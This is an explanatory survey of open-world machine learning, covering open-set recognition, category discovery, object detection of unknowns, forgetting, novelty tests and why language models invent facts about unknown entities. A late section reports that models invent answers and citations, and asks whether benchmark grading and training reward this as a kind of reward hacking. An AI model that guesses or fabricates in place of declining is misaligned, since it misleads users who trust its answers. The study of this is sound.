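Bendale and Boult avoided grouping errors by assuming that a person labels every rejected input. They tested the method on ImageNet, starting with 200 classes and adding 300 more. Learning to measure distance took 22 hours, but adding a class only required averaging its features. In a final test with 500 known and 500 unknown classes, the method scored almost 74% higher than a nearest-average classifier that could not reject anything. Much of this gain was predictable, since the other classifier would always mislabel images from the unknown classes.

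### Grouping the rejected inputs

Labelling every rejected input is slow, so later researchers have tried to automate the work. *Knowledge is Never Enough* (2019) uses web images to reduce the labelling people do for a robot. In *General Supervised Learning Framework for Open World Classification*, Bhavaraju, Basiri and Nicholson (2026) remove people from the cycle altogether.

One method groups inputs by the wrong answers a classifier gives. For example, a classifier might split its probability for a muntjac mainly between "roe deer" and "fox", and for a boar mainly between "badger" and "roe deer". The method looks for such patterns among the rejected inputs, turns each common pattern into a new class, retrains the classifier, and repeats. It raised accuracy by 27 to 69 percentage points in tests on images, text and sensor data.

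The patterns can distinguish only a limited number of new classes. Three known classes give only three possible pairs of leading answers, so a fourth new species would have to share a pair with one of the other three. Ten known classes give 45 pairs, but two new species that resemble the same two known species could still be grouped together.

### What category discovery borrows from known classes

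A related line of research starts from a large batch of unlabelled inputs. In *novel class discovery*, all of them belong to new classes. In *generalised category discovery*, some belong to known classes, and the system has to recognise those and group the rest into new classes. Methods for both tasks need the whole batch, so they cannot create a category from a single unfamiliar input when it first appears.

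The known classes help determine what counts as a category. A program could sort wildlife pictures by species, by background or by time of day, and it can learn which differences matter from labelled pictures of foxes and deer. Early methods learn features from these labels and then use *k-means* clustering, which places k centres among the inputs, assigns each input to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its inputs, and repeats the last two steps. Labelled pictures stay assigned to their own class throughout.

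Newer methods give a network an output for each new class. The unlabelled images provide some training for these outputs, which would otherwise all end up the same. Typically, the network has to give two altered copies of an image the same label, and a penalty discourages it from using only a few of its outputs.

Known classes can also serve as reference points. *When Recognition Meets Discovery* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists each image's similarity to every known class and trains the network to give similar lists to nearby images that both look new. A muntjac might score 0.5 for roe deer, 0.4 for fox and 0.1 for badger. No single score is high, but other muntjac should have similar scores. *Learning Like Humans* (Han, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead forms text descriptions of unlabelled images by analogy with labelled ones and combines these descriptions with the visual features.

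Relying on the known classes can lower accuracy on new ones. Liu and colleagues split a trained network's features into the directions of greatest variation and the remaining directions. On CIFAR-100, using only the directions of greatest variation raised accuracy on old classes by 2.9 percentage points but lowered it on new classes by 24.7. Using only the remaining directions raised accuracy on new classes by 4.1 points. These results fit the evidence that training discards information that does not help separate the known classes.

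They therefore trained recognition in the leading directions and discovery in the others. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, this raised the accuracy of SimGCD, a common base method, from 65.6% to 76.6% on old classes and from 57.7% to 60.9% on new ones. But swapping the two sets of directions gave an even higher accuracy on new classes, 63.2%, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation of why the method works.

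### How many new classes are there?

In most tests, the system is given the number of new classes to find. When the number is unknown, a common approach is to cluster all the images several times, each time with a different number of clusters, k, and keep the k that groups the labelled images most accurately. If k is too low, foxes and badgers end up in the same cluster, and if it is too high, adult foxes and cubs end up in separate ones. This works if the new classes differ from one another about as much as the known ones do.

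In *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimated the number this way for two collections. Depending on the image encoder, the estimate was 131 or 112 for 100 new bird species, and 132 or 136 for 98 new car models.

These errors barely affected the scores. With the second encoder, SimGCD correctly labelled 64.4% of the new birds when given the true number of species and 67.2% when given the estimate of 112. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the estimated number of species is right. A biologist using the system would still have to discover that it had counted 12 species too many.

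### Accuracy on old and new classes

Scoring new classes is awkward because the system's outputs for them have no names. If a system puts most muntjac in "new class 2", the tester has to match that output to the true class "muntjac". The usual solution is Hungarian matching, which pairs each output with one true class so that as many images as possible count as correct.

Wang and colleagues found that this procedure can hide errors, because it may also change the meaning of outputs that already have names. In their example, the output for a known class receives 7 images of that class and 46 of a new one. A new output receives 5 images of the new class and 44 of the known one. With the original meanings, 12 of the 102 images are correct. If the matching swaps the two meanings, the other 90 count as correct, although the system mislabelled them.

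Their stricter score fixes the meaning of the known outputs and matches only the new ones. The table gives both scores for GET, which is based on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

| Images | Old classes (strict) | New classes (usual) | New classes (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | 95.7% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.7% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
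| Birds (CUB) | 76.9% | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Cars | 92.3% | 74.6% | 70.8% |
| Aircraft | 67.7% | 58.2% | 55.7% |
| Pressed plants (Herbarium 19) | 78.5% | 41.1% | 17.1% |

Discovery works well when the classes are as different as cats and trucks, but poorly when they are hundreds of similar plants. On the plants, the usual score overstates accuracy on new classes, by 25.6 points for SimGCD, the largest gap in the tests. Liu and colleagues also used this score, so their results for similar-looking classes may be too high.

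The main error on the plants was labeling new species as old ones. Wang and colleagues reduced this error by training the network to divide its total probability between old and new classes in the right proportion. This and a second change, which keeps the new outputs distinct, raised GET's strict score on new plants from 17.1% to 43.9% but lowered accuracy on old ones from 78.5% to 63.1%. The method needs an estimate of how common new species are. SimGCD's accuracy on new plants was 43.6% when the calculation used the true share of old-species images that had labels, but 32.7% when the program estimated that share.

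### Why object detectors ignore unlisted objects

An object detector has to find each object in a picture and draw a box around it before labeling it, so it can miss an unknown object completely instead of rejecting it.

Ordinary training encourages a detector to ignore unlabelled objects. Suppose annotators draw boxes around the people and cars in a street scene but not around a horse, because "horse" is not on their list. Training treats any region that overlaps no labelled object as background, so the horse becomes an example of what to ignore. The more unlabelled horses appear in the training pictures, the better the detector gets at ignoring them.

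*Open-world object detection* tries to correct this. Its main measure is *unknown recall*, the share of unknown objects that the detector finds and marks as unknown. A detector could raise its recall by drawing boxes everywhere, so *Knowing the Unknown* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows at most 100 boxes per picture. This limit is still generous, because a detector that uses 100 boxes to find four of a picture's five unknown objects has a recall of 80% even though 96 of its boxes are wrong.

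The IPOW detector describes each region with three kinds of concept. *Discriminative* concepts separate known classes from each other, such as two legs for a person and four for a cat. *Shared* concepts, such as legs or wheels, apply to several known classes and may also apply to unknown ones. *Background* concepts describe typical surroundings, so a region that fits them poorly probably contains an object.

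In a test with 20 known classes and 60 unknown ones, the basic detector's recall on unknown objects was 21.8%. A less biased way of proposing boxes raised this to 25.9%, but adding the discriminative concepts lowered it to 23.3%. Adding the shared concepts then raised it to 45.4%, and adding the background concepts raised it to 50.4%.

The detector still often gave unknown objects a known label. For example, it might call a horse a cat because both have four legs. IPOW therefore multiplies the confidence for each known class by a measure of how completely the region matches that class's shared concepts:

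corrected confidence = original confidence × (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(η/n)

Each c is the strength of one concept, from 0 to 1, and η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose η is 1 and the concepts for "cat" are legs, fur, tail and whiskers. A horse might score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. If the original confidence in "cat" is 0.9, the correction lowers it to 0.47 for the horse, but only to 0.81 for a real cat that scores 0.9 on all four concepts. In the test, the correction reduced the number of unknown objects mislabeled as known ones from 6,264 to 3,648, and recall hardly changed, at 50.1%.

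The best earlier detector in the comparison, CROWD from 2025, had a recall of 42.9%, and the earliest, ORE from 2021, had 4.9%. On a second benchmark, where the unknown classes come from different broad groups than the known ones, IPOW's recall was only 34.7%, probably because fewer concepts carry over. Its recall on aerial photographs was 19.9%.

Lv and colleagues leave out detectors built on large image-and-text models, because the training data for those models may have included the "unknown" objects. But IPOW also uses outside knowledge, since a language model generates many of its shared concepts and CLIP turns them into numbers.

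### Why learning new classes can erase old ones

When a network trains only on new classes, its accuracy on old ones can collapse. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*, and it happens because the classes share weights. Suppose a model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights are 1. An old input of (1, 1) correctly gives 2. A new input of (1, 0) should give 3, so training on it alone raises w₁ to 3. The old input now gives 4 instead of 2, but the training loss is zero because it is computed only on the new data.

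The output layer adds to the problem. If every training picture shows a muntjac, each step raises the logit for "muntjac" and lowers those for "fox" and "badger". The network may soon label everything a muntjac, even if its features could still separate the old species.

*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) names two common remedies. One, *replay*, mixes stored examples of old classes with the new data. In the example, training on both inputs leads to weights of 3 and −1, which give the right answer for each. But replay requires storing old data, which a hospital may not be allowed to do, and a few stored pictures may not represent a class well.

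*Regularisation* penalises changes to weights that matter for the old classes. It needs no old data, but it can force a compromise between the old classes and the new one. If training in the example minimises the squared error on the new input plus the squared change in each weight, the resulting weights are 2 and 1. The new input then gives 2 instead of 3, and the old one gives 3 instead of 2. Weights of 3 and −1 would give the right output for both inputs, but nothing in the penalty favours them.

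A third approach, used by Bendale and Boult, freezes the features and adds an average feature vector, or *prototype*, for each new class without changing the old ones. Some inputs once assigned to an old class may still be assigned to a similar new one, as happened with the roe deer and the muntjac. The larger weakness is that the frozen features may not include those needed to recognize the new class. If the cat-dog network never learned a feature for wings, averaging its features over a thousand airplanes will not create one.

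The IPOW tests also measured how well a detector performs as it learns 20 more classes at a time. The table gives its mean average precision, a score out of 100 that combines how many objects it finds with how many of its boxes are right.

| Classes added | Old classes before | Old classes after | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 20 | 62.4 | 61.7 | 43.6 |
| 20 to 40 | 52.7 | 49.7 | 35.5 |
| 20 to 60 | 45.0 | 46.7 | 28.6 |

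The old classes lost at most 3 points, and in the last step they gained slightly. The new classes scored much lower than the old ones at each step. CROWD showed the same pattern, with 56.7 for the old classes and 38.9 for the new ones after the first step. Methods that protect old classes may leave the model too little freedom to learn new ones. But the later classes may also be harder to detect, and these scores are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

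### Retiring a class

Bendale and Boult's definition and the detection tests only cover adding classes to the list. But classes also go out of use, as when a manufacturer withdraws a product or a reserve removes an invasive species.

The first difficulty is telling whether a class has disappeared. Suppose muntjac made up 6% of the camera's pictures before a cull, and none appear in the next 100. The chance of seeing none would be 0.2% if the population were unchanged, but 55% if a tenth of the animals remained. Their absence from 100 pictures is therefore good evidence that the cull had an effect, but it doesn't show that every muntjac is gone.

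The simplest way to retire a class is to delete its output, but softmax then divides all the probability among the remaining classes. Suppose a picture of a muntjac has logits of 5 for "muntjac", 3 for "roe deer" and 1 for "fox". The network gives "muntjac" a probability of 87%. Without that output, it labels the same picture "roe deer" with 88% confidence, so a surviving muntjac would be recorded as a roe deer.

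It is often safer to keep the output and change what the system does with it. A picture labelled "muntjac" can go to a ranger, who decides whether the label is a mistake or the animals are back. The designer can also lower the class's prior probability without setting it to zero, so that only strong evidence produces the label.

Deleting an output also leaves most of what the network learned about the class in its earlier layers. If training on muntjac gave the network a feature for short antlers, that feature remains, and someone could probably restore the class with a new output and a few pictures. This hardly matters for muntjac, but it matters when a face recognition system has to forget a person. The surest remedy is to retrain from scratch without that person's pictures, which takes a lot of computation. Altering the weights directly takes less, but other classes use the same weights,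 so the change can damage those classes too, as in catastrophic forgetting.

A system with frozen features avoids this problem for any class added after the freeze. Muntjacs never affected how it computes features, so deleting the average of their features removes everything it learned about them. If a muntjac returns, the system will treat it as it did the first one.

### When the rules change during a task

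The methods above add classes between tasks, often with people's help. From 2019 to 2023, DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a programme called SAIL-ON that tested whether AI agents could cope with a change while they were working.

Holder and colleagues describe how the programme kept the changes secret by having ten teams design agents and six separate teams design the tests. The tasks included playing Monopoly, Angry Birds and Minecraft, and recognising images and human activities. Agents had to react at once and could not go offline to retrain.

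*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes a Monopoly simulator that could add dice, stretch a tax square over five spaces or change a property's colour. Small changes could have large effects. A player normally has to own every property of a colour before building houses on any of them. If Boardwalk alone turns lime green, its owner can build there immediately, but if Boardwalk and Park Place, the only two blue properties, both turn lime green, the strategy stays the same.

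In each trial, an agent played 100 games against three standard opponents, and one permanent change took effect at some point. The testers measured *detection* as the share of trials in which the agent reported the change after it happened and raised no false alarm before it. They measured *reaction* by dividing the agent's win rate after the change by a standard agent's win rate before it. An agent that wins 60% of games after the change scores 1.2 if the standard agent won 50% before it.

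*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports results for the strongest Monopoly agent in one evaluation. The table shows some of these results. *Attribute* changes affect values such as rents, *representation* changes rearrange the board or the colour groups, and *class* changes add new kinds of object or action.

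| Change | Detected | Win rate | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | 64% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 62% | 46% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 29% | 43% |

The agent did not need to detect a change to play well after it. It missed most of the hard representation changes but won more often than in the normal game. It chose moves by looking one step ahead and estimating the value of each position from current rents, dice and property groups. It read many of these from the board, so it probably adjusted to a new layout without having to recognise the layout as new. Holder and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the whole programme, and added that describing a change accurately did not help agents much either.

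The exception was hard class changes, where the agent's win rate fell to 29%, close to the 25% expected if all four players were equally good. Its formula could account for a new rent or a third die, but it may not have been able to represent a new kind of object or action. Physical tasks were also difficult. In a set of altered Angry Birds levels published in 2024, people adapted better than the AI agents of the time, which were much weaker than those of late 2026.

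## Do models trained on internet-scale data still meet unknown entities?

A model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, or on much of the text on the web, has come across most things that have names, but it can still meet unknown entities. Users often give it a new list to choose from, and the world keeps changing after its training ends.

### The query set is a new closed list

A vision-language model such as CLIP turns an image into one vector and a piece of text into another. Training moves the vectors of matching images and captions closer together. To classify a photograph, a user supplies a list of class names, called the *query set*. The model picks the name whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector, which is the cosine of the angle between the two. The user can change the list without retraining the model.

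Suppose the query set is "bicycle", "bus" and "dog", and the photograph shows a wheelchair. The similarities might be 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20. CLIP multiplies them by about 100 and applies softmax, which gives "bicycle" a probability of 88%. If the user adds "wheelchair" and its similarity is 0.31, "wheelchair" gets 99% and "bicycle" falls below 1%. CLIP had learned what wheelchairs look like, but it could not give that answer until the name was in the query set.

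In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024), Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues tested six models on objects missing from the query set, the list of names a model chooses from. Each model classified the 50,000 ImageNet test photographs twice, first with all 1,000 class names in the query set and then with the correct name for each photograph removed, so that every answer was wrong. The researchers accepted answers whose score passed a threshold, which they set to keep 95% of the correct answers from the first round. Even with the best-performing type of score for each model, only 46% to 58% of the accepted answers were correct.

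For CLIP, this threshold accepted about 29,500 correct answers and 34,300 wrong ones, so it accepted answers for 69% of the photographs whose names were missing. With a tenth as many of these photographs, 90% of the accepted answers would have been correct, but the threshold would still have accepted answers for 69% of the photographs whose names were missing.

Open-vocabulary detectors, which look for objects named in a query set, did worse. At the same 95% setting, only 6% to 22% of the accepted detections were correct, even though most of the seven detectors already had an entry for "background".

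Listing every noun in the dictionary is unlikely to solve the problem. When Miller and colleagues added related nouns to the query set, the models became worse both at naming known objects and at rejecting unknown ones, because each extra name is another possible wrong match. The team also tried adding meaningless strings such as "braxl" for unknown objects to match. With 2,500 of these strings, the ImageBind model's wrong answers fell from 50,000 to about 22,900, but its accuracy on known classes fell from 76.8% to 68.4%.

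### Newer models and absent objects

The six classifiers date from 2021 to 2023, so these percentages describe older models, but the underlying weakness has persisted. *What "Not" to Detect* (2025) notes that detectors designed to find an object from a description still treat the object as present. If someone asks for a red umbrella in a picture without one, such a detector tends to return the nearest match. General multimodal models, which answer questions about images in ordinary language, were no more accurate on tests of absent objects.

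Results also depend on the wording of the query. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested detectors on street scenes with artificial objects added. The open-vocabulary detectors did far better than one with a fixed list of classes, but their scores varied even between general prompts with similar meanings. A car's detector prompted with "obstacle" might therefore miss something it would have found with the prompt "object".

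Some detectors accept example pictures instead of words. *T-Rex-Omni* (2025) points out that look-alikes can mislead a detector if all its examples show the target, and adds pictures of what the detector should ignore. This should help with the paper's example of muffins that look like dogs, but users have to anticipate a look-alike before they can provide a picture of it.

A second check on the image can help a system recognize that an object is absent. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (2026) tested a robot that searches its stored images for an object somebody asks about. When the object was absent, a language model working from captions correctly rejected the request only 9% of the time. Checking every image with SAM3, a model that finds objects matching a phrase, raised this to 68%. Selecting likely images first and checking only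 those raised it to 78%, because SAM3 had fewer chances to make a false match. If each image had a 1% chance of a false match, checking 40 images would produce at least one about a third of the time, compared with 5% of the time for five images.

Training can also make models mention absent objects less often. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025), the share of responses from LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, that mentioned absent objects fell from 52.7% to 4.3%. When a detector that often reported absent objects guided the training, the share fell only to 19.3%.

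Low error rates on ordinary images don't rule out failures on unusual ones. *GHOST* (2025) generated images by searching for ones that would make a model report something that wasn't there, and the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL did so for 22.7% of them. Because the images were made to cause this mistake, the figure doesn't measure how often it happens on ordinary images.

### Too new, too rare or never real

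A language model needs no query set, since it can build any name from subword units. But *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that training encodes knowledge only up to a fixed *knowledge cutoff*, and some of that knowledge is already outdated. The training data contains little or nothing from after that date.

Suppose a doctor asks a model about three drugs. Regulators approved the first after the model's training cutoff. The second appears in only four old papers, too few for the model to have learned much about it. The third is a name that no drug has, because the doctor misread a label. Without a search tool, the model has little evidence in any of these cases beyond the name being unfamiliar.

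When a model meets an unfamiliar drug name, the safest answer is that it does not recognise the name. Suppose that of every 1,000 such names, 500 belong to rare drugs, 400 to new drugs and 100 to no drug at all. A model that always answered "there is no such drug" would be wrong 90% of the time. It would be making Reiter's closed-world assumption by treating any drug missing from its training data as nonexistent.

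Jung and Gonen (2026) tested 21 models on made-up names in *PhantomBench*. They combined parts of real names into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a large collection of web text. They counted every response as an invention unless the model declined to answer. The table shows the share of invented answers for made-up technical terms.

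| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | Where did it originate or happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (medium reasoning) | 2% | 41% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 85% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely answered yes when asked whether a made-up term existed, but when asked what such terms meant, it gave explanations for about a third of them. A question that presumes a thing exists therefore makes an invented answer more likely.

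The figures for meaning probably make the models look worse than they are. One of the made-up terms is "levamisole dermatitis", but levamisole is a real drug, and a doctor could reasonably explain the phrase as skin inflammation caused by it. The questions about places are a fairer test because the parts of a place name seldom contain the answer.

Larger models were not always better. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 explained 51% of the made-up terms, compared with 26% for the 8-billion version. Jung and Gonen also read 64 responses in which models had declined to answer, and found false claims about related things in 11 of them.

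They also compared how often models declined to answer questions about made-up names, rare real names and common real names. Across models and types of question, the rate for made-up names had a correlation of 0.76 with the rate for rare names, but only 0.32 with the rate for common ones. This supports the idea that models treat rare and non-existent things alike.

Telling models clearly that they can decline to answer seems to help. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (July 2026) tested 57 models on 200 made-up names of microbe species and instructed them to answer "NA" for unknown species. The models invented an answer 33.6% of the time overall, but the rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 92%. GPT-5 rejected 97.5% of the names.

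### Internal signals for familiar names

Some language models compute a signal that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

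They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that rewrites the numbers inside a network as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. They scored each direction by how often it was active on unknown names minus how often it was active on known ones. A direction active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. They calculated the scores separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the direction whose lowest score was highest, so that it would work for all four.

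The resulting direction was active on the invented film "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". It was also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, although some of these titles may have been in the training data.

To test whether the signal affects the model's answers, the team added a multiple of the direction to the model's internal numbers:

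x_new = x + αd

Here x is the original vector, d is the direction and α sets the strength. The smaller Gemma model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities when the "unknown" direction was added, and it also refused a question about a famous basketball player. Changing the weights so that the network could no longer produce the "unknown" direction sharply reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown.

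The "unknown" direction works partly by reducing attention to the name. Some parts of the network normally copy facts associated with a name to the place where the answer begins, and they copy less when this direction is strong. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model did not recognise the name Michael Batkin, and it declined to answer when the researchers asked which sport he plays. When they activated the features for a known answer, it said he played chess.

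The same mechanism may explain some natural errors. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The researchers think his name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, even though the model could not recall any of his papers.

A signal that detects familiar names is therefore not enough to detect unfamiliar facts about the entities they refer to. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal that could predict wrong answers when a chat model did not refuse. Their best signal had an AUROC of 0.73, which is useful but would still miss many errors.

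### Facts that appear only once

These experiments show how a model can decline to answer, but not why it would invent a fact instead. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) trace part of the cause to facts that appear only once in the training data. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no rule can predict.

Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data appear only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of further statements from the same source would be new. A model that imitates the source well should therefore produce new statements at about the same rate. But the training data doesn't show which of 365 dates is right for these statements, so nearly all of them will be false.

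"Imitates the source well" means that the model is *calibrated*. Statements that a calibrated model generates with a given probability appear in real text with about the same probability. Ordinary pretraining, which trains a model to predict text, tends to produce calibrated models.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that receive questions and can answer "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

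error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears with an answer exactly once, m is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and δ measures miscalibration. If s is 20%, m is 364 and N is 100 million, the limit is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% − δ, or 18% − δ. With one million examples, it falls to 7.7% − δ. They also proved that a calibrated method can get close to the limit. With 100 million examples, its error rate would be at most about 20.1%.

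The proof does not mean that models must make things up. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a database or a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", would never make anything up. It would be a poorly calibrated model of human text, but users would probably not mind.

The argument also doesn't explain everything that models invent. Most published articles appear many times on the web, in reference lists and on their authors' pages. Kalai and Vempala therefore found no statistical reason for a model to invent references. They suggest other causes, such as limited capacity to store so many details.

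In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns confirmed the general pattern in experiments but found that its strength varied considerably with the model and the data. The share of facts seen once is therefore not enough to predict precisely how often a particular model will invent facts.

Giving up calibration may not stop a model from making up facts. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that if a model gives substantial total probability to statements absent from its training data, it will very probably produce false statements, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data does not solve the problem if the model keeps producing new statements.

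However, the proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but not for statements that can be inferred from others. A model that has read that a woman was born on 3 May 1960 can work out that she turned 40 on 3 May 2000. Even if the second statement is unseen, it is much more likely to be true than one with a random date.

### Does grading reward guessing?

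Developers train models further after pretraining, partly so that they make things up less often. Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks work against this goal by rewarding guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so on those nine, even an answer with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

Figures in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns, in points per 100 questions, are calculated from these figures.

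| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
| Always declining | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-thinking-mini scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 points.

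Penalizing a model's errors afterwards is somewhat unfair if the question did not mention the penalty. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues therefore propose stating it in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses L points, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3.

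In this test, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer more often when the stated penalty was higher. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

The team also tried a simple remedy in which a model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the penalty, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty.

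Later models still differed widely in how often they declined to answer. Live in the Future, a secondary source, lists spring 2026 results on AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 86% instead of declining. The figure was 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of all questions correctly, so it answered about 37% wrongly.

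Differences between the models and tests may explain why the 86% seems at odds with GPT-5's success in rejecting made-up microbes. The microbe test invited models to answer "NA". An invented species also has an unfamiliar name, while a difficult question may ask for an obscure fact about something familiar, as in the Karpathy example.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) disputes the emphasis on grading. It argues that transformers invent facts because of their structure, that they still do so when the incentives are removed, and that only an outside source of truth can eliminate the problem. Better grading cannot supply a missing fact, but a model does not need the fact to decline to answer. The range from 0.5% to 92% in the microbe test is also hard to explain by a structure that nearly all language models share.

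*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested this more directly, with mixed results. It asked open-weight models 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some concerned well-known works, some concerned obscure but real ones, and some had no correct citation. Models invented citations 4.8% of the time after pretraining alone and 56.7% of the time after further training. Asking for sources sharply increased the rate of invented citations in the fully trained models but not in the pretrained ones.

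This fits the idea that developers reward answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi also predicted that invention would rise most where it was most tempting, and it did not. The models may instead have been following the instruction to provide citations. Separating these explanations would require changing the reward during training and measuring the effect.

### Facts that have gone out of date

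Kalai and Vempala's argument assumes an unchanging world, where the problem is that some facts appear too rarely in the training data. When the world changes, a fact can become outdated even if it appeared there thousands of times.

Suppose a city elects a new mayor shortly before a model's knowledge cutoff. The training data contains 5,000 statements naming the old mayor and 100 naming the new one. A model that matched these frequencies would name the old mayor 98% of the time. A model can do better if it has learned to give more weight to later dates. But if the election happens after the cutoff, the training data contains no sign of the change.

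Detecting unfamiliar names would not help, because the city and the old mayor are both familiar. Asking the model several times might not help either, since it could give the same outdated answer each time. A better response would include a date, such as "as of early 2026", so the user knows what to check.

Software changes in the same way. In April 2023, the developers of pandas, a popular Python library for working with tables, removed `append`, a function that added rows to a table. Many older programs and tutorials still use it. A language model trained on them may recommend `append`, which causes an error in newer versions of pandas.

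*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) tested seven models on 145 outdated functions and their replacements in eight Python libraries. The models often suggested the outdated function, especially when the surrounding code was also old. These suggestions are partly reasonable, since an old program may run with an old version of the library. The model needs to be told which version is installed.

Calling a removed function at least produces an error message. If a function's default settings change but its name doesn't, a program written for the old version may run and give the wrong result.

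### Following an entity through a text

A model can also get an entity's state wrong even when the text describes every change. Suppose a story begins with a key in box 1 and a coin in box 2. Someone then moves the key to box 2 and takes out the coin. Box 2 now contains only the key, but a model that relied on the first description would answer "the coin" when asked what is in box 2.

Kim and Schuster used puzzles like this in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (2023). Of the models they tested, only the GPT-3.5 family could follow the changes without special training. Kim and Schuster suggested that this was because those models had learned from large amounts of code, in which variables often change value. A smaller model learned the task from examples and could apply it to new objects and longer sequences, though its performance fell on harder versions.

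These models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how well current ones handle short puzzles. They do show that tracking changes is a separate ability from storing facts. For example, a model could have learned everything about keys and still lose track of which box a key is in.

### What editing and search repair

*Model editing* changes a network's weights to replace one fact without full retraining. An engineer could edit a model so that it names a city's new mayor, but other facts depend on this one, such as who the former mayor is and which party runs the city. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing* (2023), Cohen and colleagues found that the editing methods of the time often failed to update such related facts, and that putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

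Editing also requires someone to notice the change and supply the new fact. Search tools can do much of this automatically. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a program searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. This can help with drugs approved after the cutoff, obscure papers and new office-holders, if the collection is up to date.

The remaining errors depend heavily on what the model does when the search fails. Suppose a search finds the right document 90% of the time, and the model then answers correctly 98% of the time. Without the document, it guesses and is right 20% of the time. The total error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 80%, or 9.8%, and failed searches account for 8 of those 9.8 percentage points. If the model declined to answer half the time when the search failed, the error rate would fall to 5.8%. This is why Kalai and colleagues argue that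 search does not remove the incentive to guess.

Commercial legal tools can still fabricate information even when they search a database of cases before answering. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found fabrication rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. The search may miss the right case even when the database contains it.

Jung and Gonen observed that web search often helps commercial chatbots reject made-up names, probably because the search finds no matches. They expect search to help less in languages with less material online and with rare terms, where a few matches may not be enough to keep a chatbot from inventing an answer. Some hospitals and security agencies also cannot let a model search the web, for privacy or safety reasons.

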